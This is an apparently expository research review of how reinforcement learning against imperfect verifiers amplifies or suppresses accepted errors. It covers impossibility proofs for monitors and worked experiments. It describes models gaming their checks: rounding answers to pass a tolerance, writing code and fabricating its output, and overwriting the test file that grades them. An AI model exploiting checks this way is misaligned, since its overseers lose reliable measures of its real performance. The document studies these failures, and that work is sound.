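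By the same algebra, a strong KL penalty, though meant as a safeguard, holds the policy to the reference policy's mix of right and wrong outputs even where training would have improved on it. Li and colleagues saw this in their multiplication task. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 prompts, training without the penalty removed most of the accepted errors and reached a true accuracy of 0.978. With the penalty at β = 0.3, the errors returned to their original share and accuracy was only 0.821.

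### Sampling reaches the same ceiling

The ceiling also applies without reinforcement learning. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a simpler procedure, in which a model with fixed parameters generates outputs until one passes. For a given prompt, this is equivalent to sampling from the filtered model, so more computing time can't raise the procedure's accuracy above the probability that a passing output is correct.

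One study took programs that had passed the unit tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and ran them against the much fuller tests in the extended versions of both sets. Programs by weaker models were more likely to fail the fuller tests. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models would do worse than GPT-4o does with a single attempt. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

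*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, which sounds like the opposite. Both claims can be true if they concern different rates. Suppose every correct output passes. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and a tenth of its errors pass, accepted errors are 8% of its outputs and 29% of its accepted outputs. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its errors pass, accepted errors are 6% of its outputs and 7% of its accepted outputs. The strong model therefore has a higher ceiling even though its errors are harder to catch.

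A verifier's error rates depend on the model whose outputs it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring them again whenever the generator changes, which happens at every step of reinforcement learning.

Even with true labels, pooling accepted outputs across prompts can mislead. Suppose an easy prompt has a pass rate of 80% and 10% of its accepted outputs are wrong, while a hard prompt has a pass rate of 20% and 60% of its accepted outputs are wrong. The pooled share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 20%. After perfect filtering, both pass rates are 100% and the pooled share is 35%, although the share on each prompt hasn't changed and true reward has risen from 40% to 65%. The pooled share rose only because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted outputs. Li and colleagues found the same drift in their toy task, where pure filtering raised the pooled share by 0.057,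 so they compute the share for each prompt before averaging.

### Relabelling the accepted outputs

The two cases in the table can be the same training run, with identical policy, verdicts and gradients. Suppose the accepted outputs fall into two groups, X with a starting probability of 20% and Y with 5%. The run ends at 80% true reward if the outputs in X are the correct ones, and at 20% if those in Y are.

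Moya and colleagues use this symmetry to prove three impossibility results. They start from a training record that contains every prompt, output and verdict, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything else computable from these. The record leaves out only information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A labelling marks each possible output as correct or wrong. The results assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so a labelling must mark every rejected output as wrong but can mark each accepted output either way. For 412 + 389, the verifier accepts 161 answers, so there are 2¹⁶¹ such labellings, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸.

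The proof compares two runs that differ only in which labelling is true. Both start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same output. The verifier gives the same verdict in both runs because its code doesn't use the labelling. The trainer therefore makes the same update, so the records still match after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

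No monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from the record, because the record would be the same whether all accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong. A monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors therefore also raises one in 90% of otherwise identical runs without them. Logging more steps or asking the same verifier about more outputs doesn't help.

Even if we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, the record of verdicts doesn't show which ones. If a labelling of the accepted outputs includes both correct and wrong ones, reversing every label gives another labelling that does too. Both labellings are consistent with the verdicts and with some accepted outputs being wrong. Any guess about a particular output is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them a monitor using this record is wrong with probability at least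 one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

Reducing errors might not require identifying each one, so Moya and colleagues also consider a controller that uses the record to adjust the updates. They require selective control, which means that the probability of accepted errors must fall whenever it is positive, and the probability of correct outputs must not fall. If X is correct, the controller must make Y rarer without making X rarer, and if Y is correct, it must do the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so the controller makes the same update and fails in at least one. It can always reduce accepted errors by making all accepted outputs rarer, but this makes correct outputs rarer too.

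Common ways of restraining training have the same limit. A KL penalty bounds how far the probability of accepted errors can move, because a policy at KL divergence K from the reference policy can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most ten percentage points. In the two worked cases, the filtered model has a divergence of 1.39, which allows a change of up to 83 points and so restricts very little. The bound is also the same for increases and decreases.

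Moya and colleagues also examine a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, which has no effect when every output passes because the gradient is already zero. Another penalty keeps the odds between two accepted outputs near their reference value. If the policy has learned to favour the correct output more than the reference policy did, this penalty undoes the improvement. Any of these methods may work on a particular task, but none can guarantee selective control, because they use only the policy, the verdicts and a fixed reference.

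### An older version of the argument

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar theorem for agents that act in an environment over many steps. The agent sees an observed reward, which may differ from the true reward in any way. For each possible true reward r between 0 and 1, there is an opposite world with true reward 1 − r and a different corruption that produces the same observations, so whatever the agent gains in one world it loses in the other. An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. Under the theorem, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

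Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If the robot suspects that the shower reward is corrupt and bakes cakes instead, the cake reward might be the corrupt one. They admit that the theorem isn't surprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

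In the setting that Moya and colleagues study, the verdicts are more closely connected to whether outputs are good. The verifier rejects only bad outputs, so its verdicts rule out a great many ways of labelling outputs as good or bad. But the verdicts still cannot distinguish good accepted outputs from bad ones, and after saturation the verifier accepts nearly all the policy's outputs.

### How much rests on the assumptions

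These results show that no method can succeed under every labelling, but a method could still succeed under the true one. Many of the 2¹⁶¹ labellings are absurd, such as the one in which 730 is the only correct answer to 412 + 389, and one could fairly object that nobody needs protection against those.

The symmetry still matters because the record of verdicts is equally probable under every labelling, so it can't rule out even the absurd ones. Someone who knows exactly what the checker accepts, and is 70% sure that everything it accepts is correct, should still be 70% sure after a million training steps of verdicts. Any further confidence has to come from something other than the verdicts.

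The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed. In practice, developers add tests or tighten thresholds during training, and the new verdicts can provide new information. If a stricter checker that never rejects correct outputs rejects an output that the old one accepted, that output is wrong. But the verdicts still don't show whether an output that passes both checkers is correct. In the sums example, cutting the tolerance from 10% to 1% reduces the accepted answers from 161 to the 17 between 793 and 809. These still include 800, so a model that always rounds to 800 would keep its perfect score on this prompt.

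Assuming no false negatives makes the monitor's task easier, so dropping the assumption doesn't help the monitor. If the verifier may reject correct outputs, even more labellings fit its verdicts, including all the pairs that the proofs use. But false negatives do change the forecast from the filter. Suppose the reference policy writes accepted correct outputs 5% of the time, accepted errors 20% of the time, and correct outputs that the verifier rejects another 20% of the time. True reward starts at 25%, and filtering out the rejected outputs lowers it to 20%. The ceiling is the same as without false negatives, but true reward now falls to it instead of rising to it. False negatives also weaken the case for selective control, because reducing accepted errors without reducing the pass rate no longer ensures that correct outputs become more common overall.

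Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised, continuous form of training with exact gradients, but the argument that the records match holds for any procedure whose updates depend only on the record and on chance. This includes ordinary GRPO with sampled outputs.

The most important assumption is that the monitor has no prior knowledge of what correct outputs look like. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out labellings, and that their argument no longer applies once that knowledge rules out the labellings their proofs compare. Even then, someone must still find updates that reduce the errors and keep the correct outputs.

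Many practical warning signs implicitly depend on such knowledge. In the sums example, the record shows the model switching from column addition to rounding. A developer would treat this switch as a bad sign only if they already believed that column addition was the better method. If the task were to estimate, the same switch would be a good sign.

### Why reading the outputs helps

A person who reads the model's answers has no more data than the monitor in the theorem, since the record already contains every output, but the person also knows how to add. If the model answers 800 to 412 + 389, they can work out that the sum is 801 and rule out every labelling that marks 800 as correct. The record helps them by showing which of the 161 accepted answers the model gives, and so which ones are worth checking.

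The same applies to a program that computes exact sums, or to a second test suite that covers cases the first one missed. Moya and colleagues use the term "audit" for a check that reveals the true label of an accepted output, and they use audits to correct the training updates. An audit establishes the label of only the output it checks. To infer anything about other outputs, we need a further assumption, for instance that a model which rounded here has rounded elsewhere, or that the audited outputs are a random sample of the accepted ones.

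Rechecking accepted outputs with the same verifier can't show whether they are correct. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests both to select programs and to grade them. Scoring held-out prompts with the training verifier has the same weakness. It can show whether the pass rate carries over to new prompts, but the passing outputs may be wrong there too.

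*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores with manual checks of the solutions. As models generated more candidate solutions per problem, accuracy generally rose by both measures. Manually checked accuracy stayed below the automatic score at every number of samples, so extra sampling didn't remove the errors that the automatic scoring accepted. The gap was larger on harder benchmarks. We would expect a persistent gap from the filter calculation, although these models were being sampled, not trained.

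According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adding more judging models can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted when the judges share blind spots. Human readers can have the same blind spots. Almost anyone can check a three-digit sum, but a reader who can't follow a long proof may have to judge it by its layout and final line, roughly as the verifier did.

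## What decides whether training settles on accepted errors?

At the optimum with a KL penalty, the ratio of correct outputs to accepted errors for each prompt is the same as before training. Real training instead takes many small gradient steps, often with a weak KL penalty or none, and these steps change the ratio. The direction of the change depends largely on what the model tends to output at the start and on the number of prompts for which the verifier accepts the same mistake.

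### Two accepted answers to one prompt

Take a single prompt and give every possible output y its own adjustable score θ, which a softmax turns into a probability π(y). If p is the pass rate, plain gradient ascent changes the score of y at the rate π(y)(r(y) − p). For an accepted output this is π(y)(1 − p), so a common accepted output gains faster than a rare one, simply because the policy writes it more often and collects the reward more often. Subtracting the rates of two accepted outputs gives the change in their log-odds:

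$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - p)$$

Li and colleagues use this equation to show that gradient ascent behaves differently from the filter even on one prompt. Suppose an accepted error has probability 0.30 and the correct answer 0.10, and the verifier rejects everything else. The pass rate is 0.40, and the log-odds move towards the error at a rate of 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Later in training, the error might have probability 0.85 and the correct answer 0.14. The gap between them is much wider, but the pass rate is 0.99, so the log-odds move at a rate of only 0.71 × 0.01, or about 0.007. The balance between the two answers therefore barely changes once the pass rate is close to 1.

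Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces the slowdown. With very large groups, the factor 1 − p becomes √((1 − p)/p), and the two rates are 0.24 and 0.07. With groups of eight, the division helps much less.

With exact gradients, the shift never quite ends. In the simplest case, with only one rejected output, the failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time. Doubling the ratio of the two accepted outputs' probabilities then requires at least four times as much training as the run has had so far. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for GRPO that, among competing correct outputs, the one that starts ahead ends up with all the probability in the limit of endless training. The algebra uses only the fact that the outputs earn the same reward, so the result also covers an accepted error that starts ahead of the correct answer.

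Rad and colleagues also point out that an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The 10% tolerance in the sums example accepts 730 for 412 + 389, but this flaw does no harm if the model never answers 730.

### Hack bias and leakage

A neural network has no separate score for each output. Its outputs share parameters, so training away from one wrong answer can also make a correct answer rarer. Moya and colleagues derive an equation that allows for this. Here g and h are again the probabilities of correct outputs and accepted errors, and q is the errors' share of the accepted outputs. Let s_g, s_h and s_n be the average directions in parameter space that make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more probable. Then

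$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{g} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_h - s_g)\cdot(s_g - s_n) + q\,\lVert s_h - s_g\rVert^2\Big]$$

Moya and colleagues call the last term hack bias, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether the step from rejected outputs to correct ones also leads from correct outputs to accepted errors. Leakage adds to hack bias if it does, but if the step leads the opposite way, leakage counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it. Both effects share the factor p(1 − p), so they fade as the run saturates.

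When there are three outputs, one of each kind, and each has its own score, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. The errors' share then grows only if it is already above one half, which agrees with the one-prompt equation above.

The sums example gives a much lower threshold. Suppose the model has two parameters, one that sets how often it rounds and one that sets how carefully it adds by columns. Rounded answers always pass, and column additions pass unless the model slips, which it initially does 10% of the time. Leakage is then −0.1, because learning to avoid slips makes correct answers more common. Hack bias is almost exactly q. The share of accepted errors therefore grows once it exceeds about a tenth, and the threshold falls further as slips become rarer. Rounding gains easily because every slip counts against column addition, the only method that produces correct answers.

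Following the exact gradient from three starting points until the pass rate reaches 99.9% gives these results:

| Answers by rounding at the start | Pass rate at the start | True reward at the start | Answers by rounding at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 6% | 93% |
| 20% | 92% | 72% | 47% | 52% |
| 50% | 95% | 45% | 87% | 13% |

The checker and the slip rate are the same in all three rows. Only the initial habit differs, and it determines whether the model learns to add. In the middle row, true reward rises slowly to 73% before falling, because at first the model gains more from avoiding slips than it loses by rounding more.

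Moya and colleagues observed the same three patterns in contextual bandits, simplified problems in which the policy makes a single choice for each input. When errors made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, true reward rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint always passed. They first gave the model supervised training on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected ones, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Afterwards, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

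If the model had reproduced that mixture exactly, with one correct output and one accepted error per prompt, the one-prompt equation would predict no drift. But the model can copy a hint the same way on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules to a new sequence each time. That difference probably explains much of the collapse, though this experiment didn't isolate its effect.

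### When many prompts accept the same mistake

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing a wrong answer across prompts in a multiplication task with 64 prompts, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The setups range from a different wrong answer for each prompt to the same one for all 64. The false-positive rate stays the same throughout, because the verifier accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each prompt.

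Li and colleagues first trained a small transformer on examples that included a few of the designated wrong answers. Its hack fraction, the share of accepted outputs that are errors, averaged over prompts, was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, reinforcement learning reduced the hack fraction to 0.025, and true accuracy was 0.974. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the hack fraction rose to 0.160, and true accuracy was 0.840.

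The reason lies in the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. On a prompt that accepts the wrong answer, the answer earns 1, which is 1 − p above the average, and training makes it more probable. On a prompt that rejects it, the answer earns 0, which is p below the average, and training makes it less probable. Because the prompts share parameters, both changes carry over to the other prompts. If the model is equally likely to write the wrong answer everywhere and the changes carry over equally, the net push is proportional to

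$$u - p$$

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept the wrong answer.

Suppose the verifier accepts the mistake on 48 of the 64 prompts, so u is 0.75. At a pass rate of 0.5 the push is +0.25, and at a pass rate of 0.9 it is −0.15. Training can therefore make a mistake more common early on and remove it later. If the verifier accepts the mistake on every prompt, no prompt pushes it down, and the push stays positive until the pass rate reaches 1.

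In a real model, u needs weighting, because a prompt on which the model never writes the wrong answer doesn't push it toward or away from that answer. Li and colleagues tested this with base models that were equally prone to one wrong answer on every prompt, changing only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. Sharing parameters reduced the accepted errors whenever the verifier rejected the answer on at least some prompts, even when it accepted the answer on half of them.

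The formula is only a guide to direction. Other effects between prompts were about as large as the one it describes. With the weighting included, its predicted sign matched the exact sign on 70% of the prompts that Li and colleagues probed.

A control experiment gives stronger evidence that sharing parameters across prompts is responsible. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer, so an update on one prompt couldn't affect another. With shared parameters, each doubling of the number of prompts for which the verifier accepted the same mistake raised the hack fraction by 0.021 on average. With separate copies, the increase was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the separate copies' hack fraction fell by 0.090 and their true accuracy reached 0.959.

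In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts that shared a mistake and the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted per prompt, each over an eightfold range. Sharing explained 43% of the variation in how far the mix of correct answers and errors moved, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

### The size of the steps

The result of 0.160 is less secure than it looks. It averages ten runs whose hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median, 0.11, was below the starting value. One collapsed run accounts for much of the average. The learning rate also matters a great deal, as the changes in the hack fraction from its starting value show:

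| Learning rate (Adam) | Wrong answer accepted on 1 prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

A widely accepted mistake does better than a narrowly accepted one at every learning rate in the table, but whether either grows depends on the rate. High rates can amplify even a mistake that passes on only one prompt, and true accuracy in that condition fell to 0.275 at the highest rate shown. The copies with separate parameters didn't remove this dependence in general. A simpler policy with a separate table of probabilities for each prompt also accumulated more errors at higher learning rates, whether or not the prompts shared a mistake.

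The amplification is clearer with other training methods. With GRPO in groups of eight, the hack fraction fell by 0.103 when each mistake passed on only one prompt and rose by 0.663 when the same mistake passed on every prompt. With plain gradient ascent and a mistake that passed on every prompt, all accepted outputs ended up wrong.

Almost none of this showed in the verifier reward. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts, the reward finished at 0.997 or higher at all four learning rates in the table, while the hack fraction fell slightly at one rate and rose by 0.869 at another. Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate whose reward was within 0.001 of the best, which is why their main result looks comparatively mild.

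### Inheritance or amplification?

Li and colleagues designed the experiment to address a disagreement about where accepted errors come from. A trained model may inherit them from its base model, or reinforcement learning may amplify them until a rare trick becomes the usual behaviour.

The best evidence for inheritance comes from a comparison by Zhang (2026) of incomplete and repaired test suites for short Python programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the incomplete suites raised training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. Wrong programs that passed did not become more likely over 800 steps.

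The best evidence for amplification comes from Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who let models overwrite the test file that graded them. They first trained six models on worked examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained this trick. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models trained without this first step, two discovered the trick, and their true reward plateaued. In these experiments the trick appeared in as many as 80–90% of outputs.

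Li and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how widely the same error passes. A missing test case lets through a particular wrong program on a particular task, while overwriting the test file works on every task. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis, and nobody has estimated u for either setting. It also doesn't quite fit Zhang's runs. Based on Li and colleagues' own experiment, narrowly accepted errors should have become rarer in those runs, but they only failed to become more common.

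Differences in breadth can't explain everything either, because all six prepared models in Khalifa and colleagues' study could have exploited the verifier in the same way, and most didn't. Gupta and Joshi note that both models that collapsed were Qwen models, and that Llama-3.1-8B didn't adopt the trick even after seeing it. How easily a particular model repeats an error seems to matter as much as how often the verifier would accept it. Egashira and colleagues made a similar point using conditional advantage, their measure of how much a feature of an output improves its chance of passing.

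Some of the disagreement is also about what to count. In the earlier filter example that started with 20% correct outputs and 5% accepted errors, the errors grew to nearly 20% of all outputs but stayed at a fifth of the accepted ones. A study would therefore report a fourfold amplification if it counted errors among all outputs, but pure inheritance if it measured their share of accepted outputs.

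### Errors that strike at random

Li and colleagues also count studies of random verifier noise as support for inheritance. These studies mostly find that training tolerates a surprising amount of error, but they concern a different kind of error.

Suppose two verifiers each pass 20% of wrong answers. The first decides randomly each time, so any wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.2, and the policy can do better only by answering correctly. The second always passes the same 20% of possible wrong answers. Each of those earns full reward every time, so the policy can learn to produce them. Training can therefore settle on accepted errors only with the second verifier, even though both have the same measured error rate.

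For errors that depend only on whether the output is correct, Rad and colleagues derive a simple rule. Let the verifier reject correct outputs at a rate δ_FN and pass wrong ones at a rate δ_FP. A correct output then earns 1 − δ_FN on average and a wrong one earns δ_FP. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A verifier that rejects 10% of correct outputs and passes 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. If J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong outputs. If J is 0, the policy drifts without direction, and if J is negative, wrong outputs take over.

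Rad and colleagues predict that as long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. A J of 0.5 should roughly double the number of steps needed. The prediction assumes unlimited training, no KL penalty, and a model that produces a correct output at least occasionally.

Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs under different levels of random noise. Accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Within a fixed training budget, however, slower learning still meant a worse model. Two runs with a J of 0.3 finished with scores of 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 without noise. The lower score came from the run in which most of the errors were false positives.

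In other experiments, random flips did little damage at moderate rates. Gupta and Joshi recount that Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. With 40% inverted, a general habit of answering wrongly is rewarded on 40% of questions but not on the other 60%, so the shared parameters are still trained mostly on correct verdicts.

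Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f)A, which has the same sign as A as long as f is below one half. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average share of tests passed stayed within one percentage point of the result without noise. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, so the true drops could be larger. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

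Noise did more harm when it flipped verdicts on individual outputs. At a rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues measured final losses of two to three points for Qwen3 8B, compared with almost none when whole groups flipped, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. Individual flips disturb the ranking within a group. If a saturated model produces eight correct outputs that would all pass, and each verdict flips with probability 0.1, then 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. These groups provide a training signal again, but it pushes against correct answers chosen at random.

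Gupta and Joshi collect several harsher results. Lv and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B collapse when 30% of rewards were inverted, although J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, using a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points, so some of the damage came from the training setup. A KL penalty also changes the prediction, because training stops at a balance point that depends on J, and more steps can't close the remaining gap.

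### Why a positive J gives no guarantee

The rule for J fails when the verifier's errors depend on what the model writes. In the sums example that begins with 50% rounding, half of the model's answers are accepted errors and another 5% are slips that the checker rejects. The checker passes 91% of the model's wrong answers and all its correct ones, so J is 0.09. Under the rule, a positive J should make wrong answers rarer, but true reward falls from 45% to 13%.

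In their derivation, Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. Here the checker always accepts rounding and never accepts a slip, so training replaces wrong answers that fail with wrong answers that pass. The false-positive rate on the model's own outputs then approaches 1 and J approaches 0, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Plesner and colleagues state that their random flips don't represent persistent blind spots, but they also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

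Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run and scored a different policy's outputs, so the comparison can't show which of their differences caused the gap. The policy trained with the smaller judge still finished above the untrained model's 0.487, so training had improved the model before the decline began.

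## What happens in experiments where true quality is known?

Experimenters can only measure the harm from errors a verifier accepts if they can recognise those errors, so the clearest experiments use tasks that a program can score exactly. The experimenter plants a known fault in a copy of the exact scorer, trains a model against the faulty copy, and records the true reward with the intact scorer. Egashira and colleagues did this for arithmetic, and Arunkumar and colleagues for explanations of access decisions.

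### Decimal sums with planted faults

A typical problem in the arithmetic study is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and set the difficulty so that both started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an intact checker. At each of 500 steps, the model answered 64 problems four times each. No problem appeared in more than one step, so the model couldn't raise its score by memorising answers.

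After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 fresh problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Intact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes any answer within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
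| Passes any answer within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did the least damage, as the rule for J predicts. The largest loss they caused was 13.5 points, when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers. Egashira and colleagues class this as a delay, although OLMo hadn't caught up after 500 steps. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only slowed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

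The last four faults in the table pass particular wrong answers every time. With these faults, Qwen lost at least 16 points and OLMo at least 39. The broad pattern held across three seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### How a tolerance stalled training

With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepts any answer between about 71.67 and 87.60 when the correct answer is 79.637. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, when nine tenths of the run remained. After that, almost every output earned the full reward and the true reward stalled.

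With groups of four, little signal remained. At a pass rate of 99%, about 96% of groups are uniform, so only two or three of the 64 problems in a step produce any update. At 99.9%, a mixed group appears about once every four steps.

The 100% tolerance is ten times as wide as the 10% tolerance and passes anything between zero and twice the right answer, but it lowered final accuracy by only another 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. Widening a tolerance has little effect once nearly every wrong answer already falls inside it.

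True reward rose from 20.6% to 69.2% before the stall, but some of that rise may not be new skill. The untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right when it sampled more conservatively, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1. Training with any verifier tends to make a model's outputs more consistent, which could account for a good part of the rise.

Before training, OLMo got at least one of 16 attempts right on 75.8% of problems. After training with the 10% tolerance, that figure fell to 70.4%, whereas training with the intact checker raised it to 96.2%. So training with the tolerance made OLMo right more often on average, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all.

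### Whether the trainer discarded uniform groups

Egashira and colleagues trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, as Gupta and Joshi note, filters out groups in which every output gets the same reward. If the trainer kept sampling until it had a full batch of groups with mixed rewards, the policy would have kept receiving substantial updates after step 50, and a shortage of signal couldn't explain why it stopped improving.

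It seems very likely that the trainer kept uniform groups in the batch with advantages of zero, though Egashira and colleagues don't address this directly. The study used Hugging Face's training library, TRL, and the company's *Paper Index* lists the part of DAPO that discards uniform groups as unsupported there. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the library's "dapo" setting changes how the loss averages over the words of an output. Egashira and colleagues also treat the 256 outputs from each step as an unbiased sample for estimating rewards and error rates, which they could hardly do if the trainer had discarded the uniform groups.

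The library also leaves the KL penalty off by default, and the study's list of settings gives no value for it. The balance between right answers and wrong answers the verifier accepts could therefore probably shift during these runs, which it could not do for a policy at the KL-penalised optimum.

### Two keywords, two outcomes

With both the "Certainly" and "python" faults, the checker passes any output that contains the word, whether or not the output is correct. Yet Qwen finished at 64.3% with one fault and 0.6% with the other.

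In both runs, the model added the word and also changed the rest of its answer. With "Certainly", it learned to open with a cheerful phrase and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it learned to write a program and make up the program's output, since nothing ran the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 as the answer to the problem above.

The second run resembles the choice between rounding and column addition. Working step by step fails whenever the model makes a mistake, while an output containing code always passes, so training moves the model away from the method that produces right answers. By contrast, the model can open with "Certainly" and still work carefully.

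Repeated attempts show that the two failures differ in kind as well as in size. After training with "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, about the same as the 91.0% it reached with the intact checker. It could still find the right answer, but the checker no longer made that answer more frequent. After training with "python", it solved only 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training. A developer might recover the first model's ability by sampling several answers and choosing well, but the second model's samples would usually contain no right answer.

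The fault also has to be consistent to cause a complete collapse. When the checker passed wrong outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen at first seemed to be heading for collapse, then began to recover after about step 100 and ended somewhat below the clean result. At 50%, neither model exploited the fault and training was nearly normal.

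If a policy always writes code and gets the sums wrong, and the checker passes it 80% of the time, then 59% of groups of four still contain at least one failure. A right answer always passes, so it has an advantage in those groups, and the signal toward correct arithmetic survives. If the checker passes the wrong sums 100% of the time, that signal disappears because no group contains a failure.

The policy must also be able to produce outputs that trigger the checker's error. When the checker passed wrong outputs whose length was within a set range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300, close to the average length that outputs reached under clean training.

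### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues wanted a quantity that would separate words like "Certainly" from words like "python" before training. For a pattern t, let S_t be the set of sampled outputs that contain it, and let A* be an output's advantage when the intact checker does the scoring. The conditional advantage is the average

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

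A pattern's conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the pattern are right more often than other outputs for the same problem, and negative if they are right less often. If one of four outputs is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right output and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in this group, while a phrase that appears only in wrong outputs has −0.58. Calculating conditional advantage requires true verdicts, so a developer who has only the faulty checker can't do it.

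To test the idea, the researchers collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They kept 149 phrases made only of ordinary words. Thirty had a positive conditional advantage, and the researchers trained a separate model for each, with a checker that passed any output containing the phrase. They did the same for a random quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative one. These runs lasted up to 300 steps. Eighteen stopped early at a four-hour time limit, because some collapsing models wrote extremely long outputs.

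Four of the phrases illustrate the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

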